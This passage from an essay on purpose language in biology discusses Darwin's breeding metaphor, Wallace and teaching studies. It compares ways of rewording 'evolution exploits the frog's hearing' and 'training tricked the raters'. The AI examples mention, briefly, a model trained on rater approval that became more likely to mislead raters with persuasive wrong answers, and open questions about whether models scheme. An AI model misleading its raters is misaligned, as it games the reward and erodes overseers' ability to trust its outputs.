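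Those examples treat flies, ants and genes as agents. The best example for natural selection itself is Darwin's discovery of it, which the metaphor may have helped even though it misled many of his readers. According to Blancke and colleagues, historians think that the comparison with breeding helped Darwin turn his early ideas into a full theory, and one of them suggests that it let him test the theory against the large amount of data that breeders had collected. The historian Robert Richards even argues that Darwin pictured selection as the work of an intelligent being with foresight.

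Wallace is a counterexample to the claim that the metaphor was needed. He arrived at the same theory while insisting, in a passage Blancke and colleagues quote, that domestic and wild varieties were so different that what was true of one was almost sure not to be true of the other. But two discoverers are a very small sample. A better test, which nobody seems to have run, would give two groups of biologists the same puzzling behaviour, ask only one group what the animal is trying to do, and compare their hypotheses.

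### Ways of rewording

The strictest remedy would be to stop talking about purposes altogether. Varella (2018), in *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology and Evolution*, expects this to fail in teaching. He compares it to drug prohibition and abstinence-only sex education, and says that suppressed purpose thinking returns in a worse form. The comparison is weak evidence about biology lessons, but writers do find such a ban hard to keep. Alex Rosenberg, who thinks there are no purposes in nature, tried to describe an ant colony without phrases like "in order to", but admits in a passage that Freestone quotes that he "didn't entirely succeed".

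Teachers could show students where purpose language fits. *Self-regulatory and metacognitive instruction regarding student conceptions* describes lessons that contrast the statement that a man exercises in order to get bigger muscles with the statement that a virus mutated in order to become more contagious. Only the first is correct, because the virus had no purpose. The study's title refers to effects on students' confidence and mental load, which are different from whether students later make fewer mistakes about evolution.

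Writers mostly use smaller repairs. The table applies three of them to two sentences.

| Repair | "Evolution exploits the frog's hearing" | "Training tricked the raters" |
|---|---|---|
| Scare quotes | Evolution "exploits" the frog's hearing. | Training "tricked" the raters. |
| Translation into selection terms | Chucks became common because females already preferred such sounds and chose the males that made them. | Raters approved of persuasive wrong answers more often than sound ones, so training made wrong answers more common. |
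| Naming the product | Male frogs exploit the females' hearing. | The model tricked the raters. |

Scare quotes keep the sentence short but leave unclear which of the verb's implications the writer doubts. In the second sentence, he might doubt that training meant to mislead anyone, or that the raters were misled at all. Scare quotes also work only on readers who stop to think about them. If explanations that appeal to purpose seem right until people reflect, a hurried reader may remember the verb without the scare quotes.

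Replacing "exploits" with a literal description does most to remove the false suggestion of an agent. In the frog's case, the literal sentence is longer and loses the comparison, conveyed by "exploits", with guppies and other animals whose males benefit from an existing preference. But it makes explicit the claim that the females' preference came before the chuck, which Ron's experiments cast doubt on and which a reader could easily miss in the original.

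The translation about training leaves out the more important fact that the raters believed the wrong answers and didn't just like their layout, so a writer who knows this has to add it.

Translations may be simple enough for beginners. American teaching standards usually leave the full explanation of natural selection, with variation, inheritance and differences in survival and reproduction, until students are at least 13. *Young Children Can Be Taught Basic Natural Selection* (Kelemen, Emmons and colleagues, 2013) argues that much younger children can learn a basic version of it.

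Naming the product rather than the process works well for the frogs. "Male frogs exploit the females' hearing" is as short as the original, and the males really do benefit. However, it describes what the males do but not how they came to do it. Some readers may think the frogs are scheming, but most know enough about frogs not to.

Readers can't correct "the model tricked the raters" in the same way, because they don't know whether a language model can scheme, and researchers disagree about it. The new sentence may therefore suggest intent more strongly than the old one. It also leaves out the score and the people who chose it. "Training on the raters' approval made the model more likely to mislead them" restores the score and leaves the model's intent open, though it still omits who decided to train on approval.
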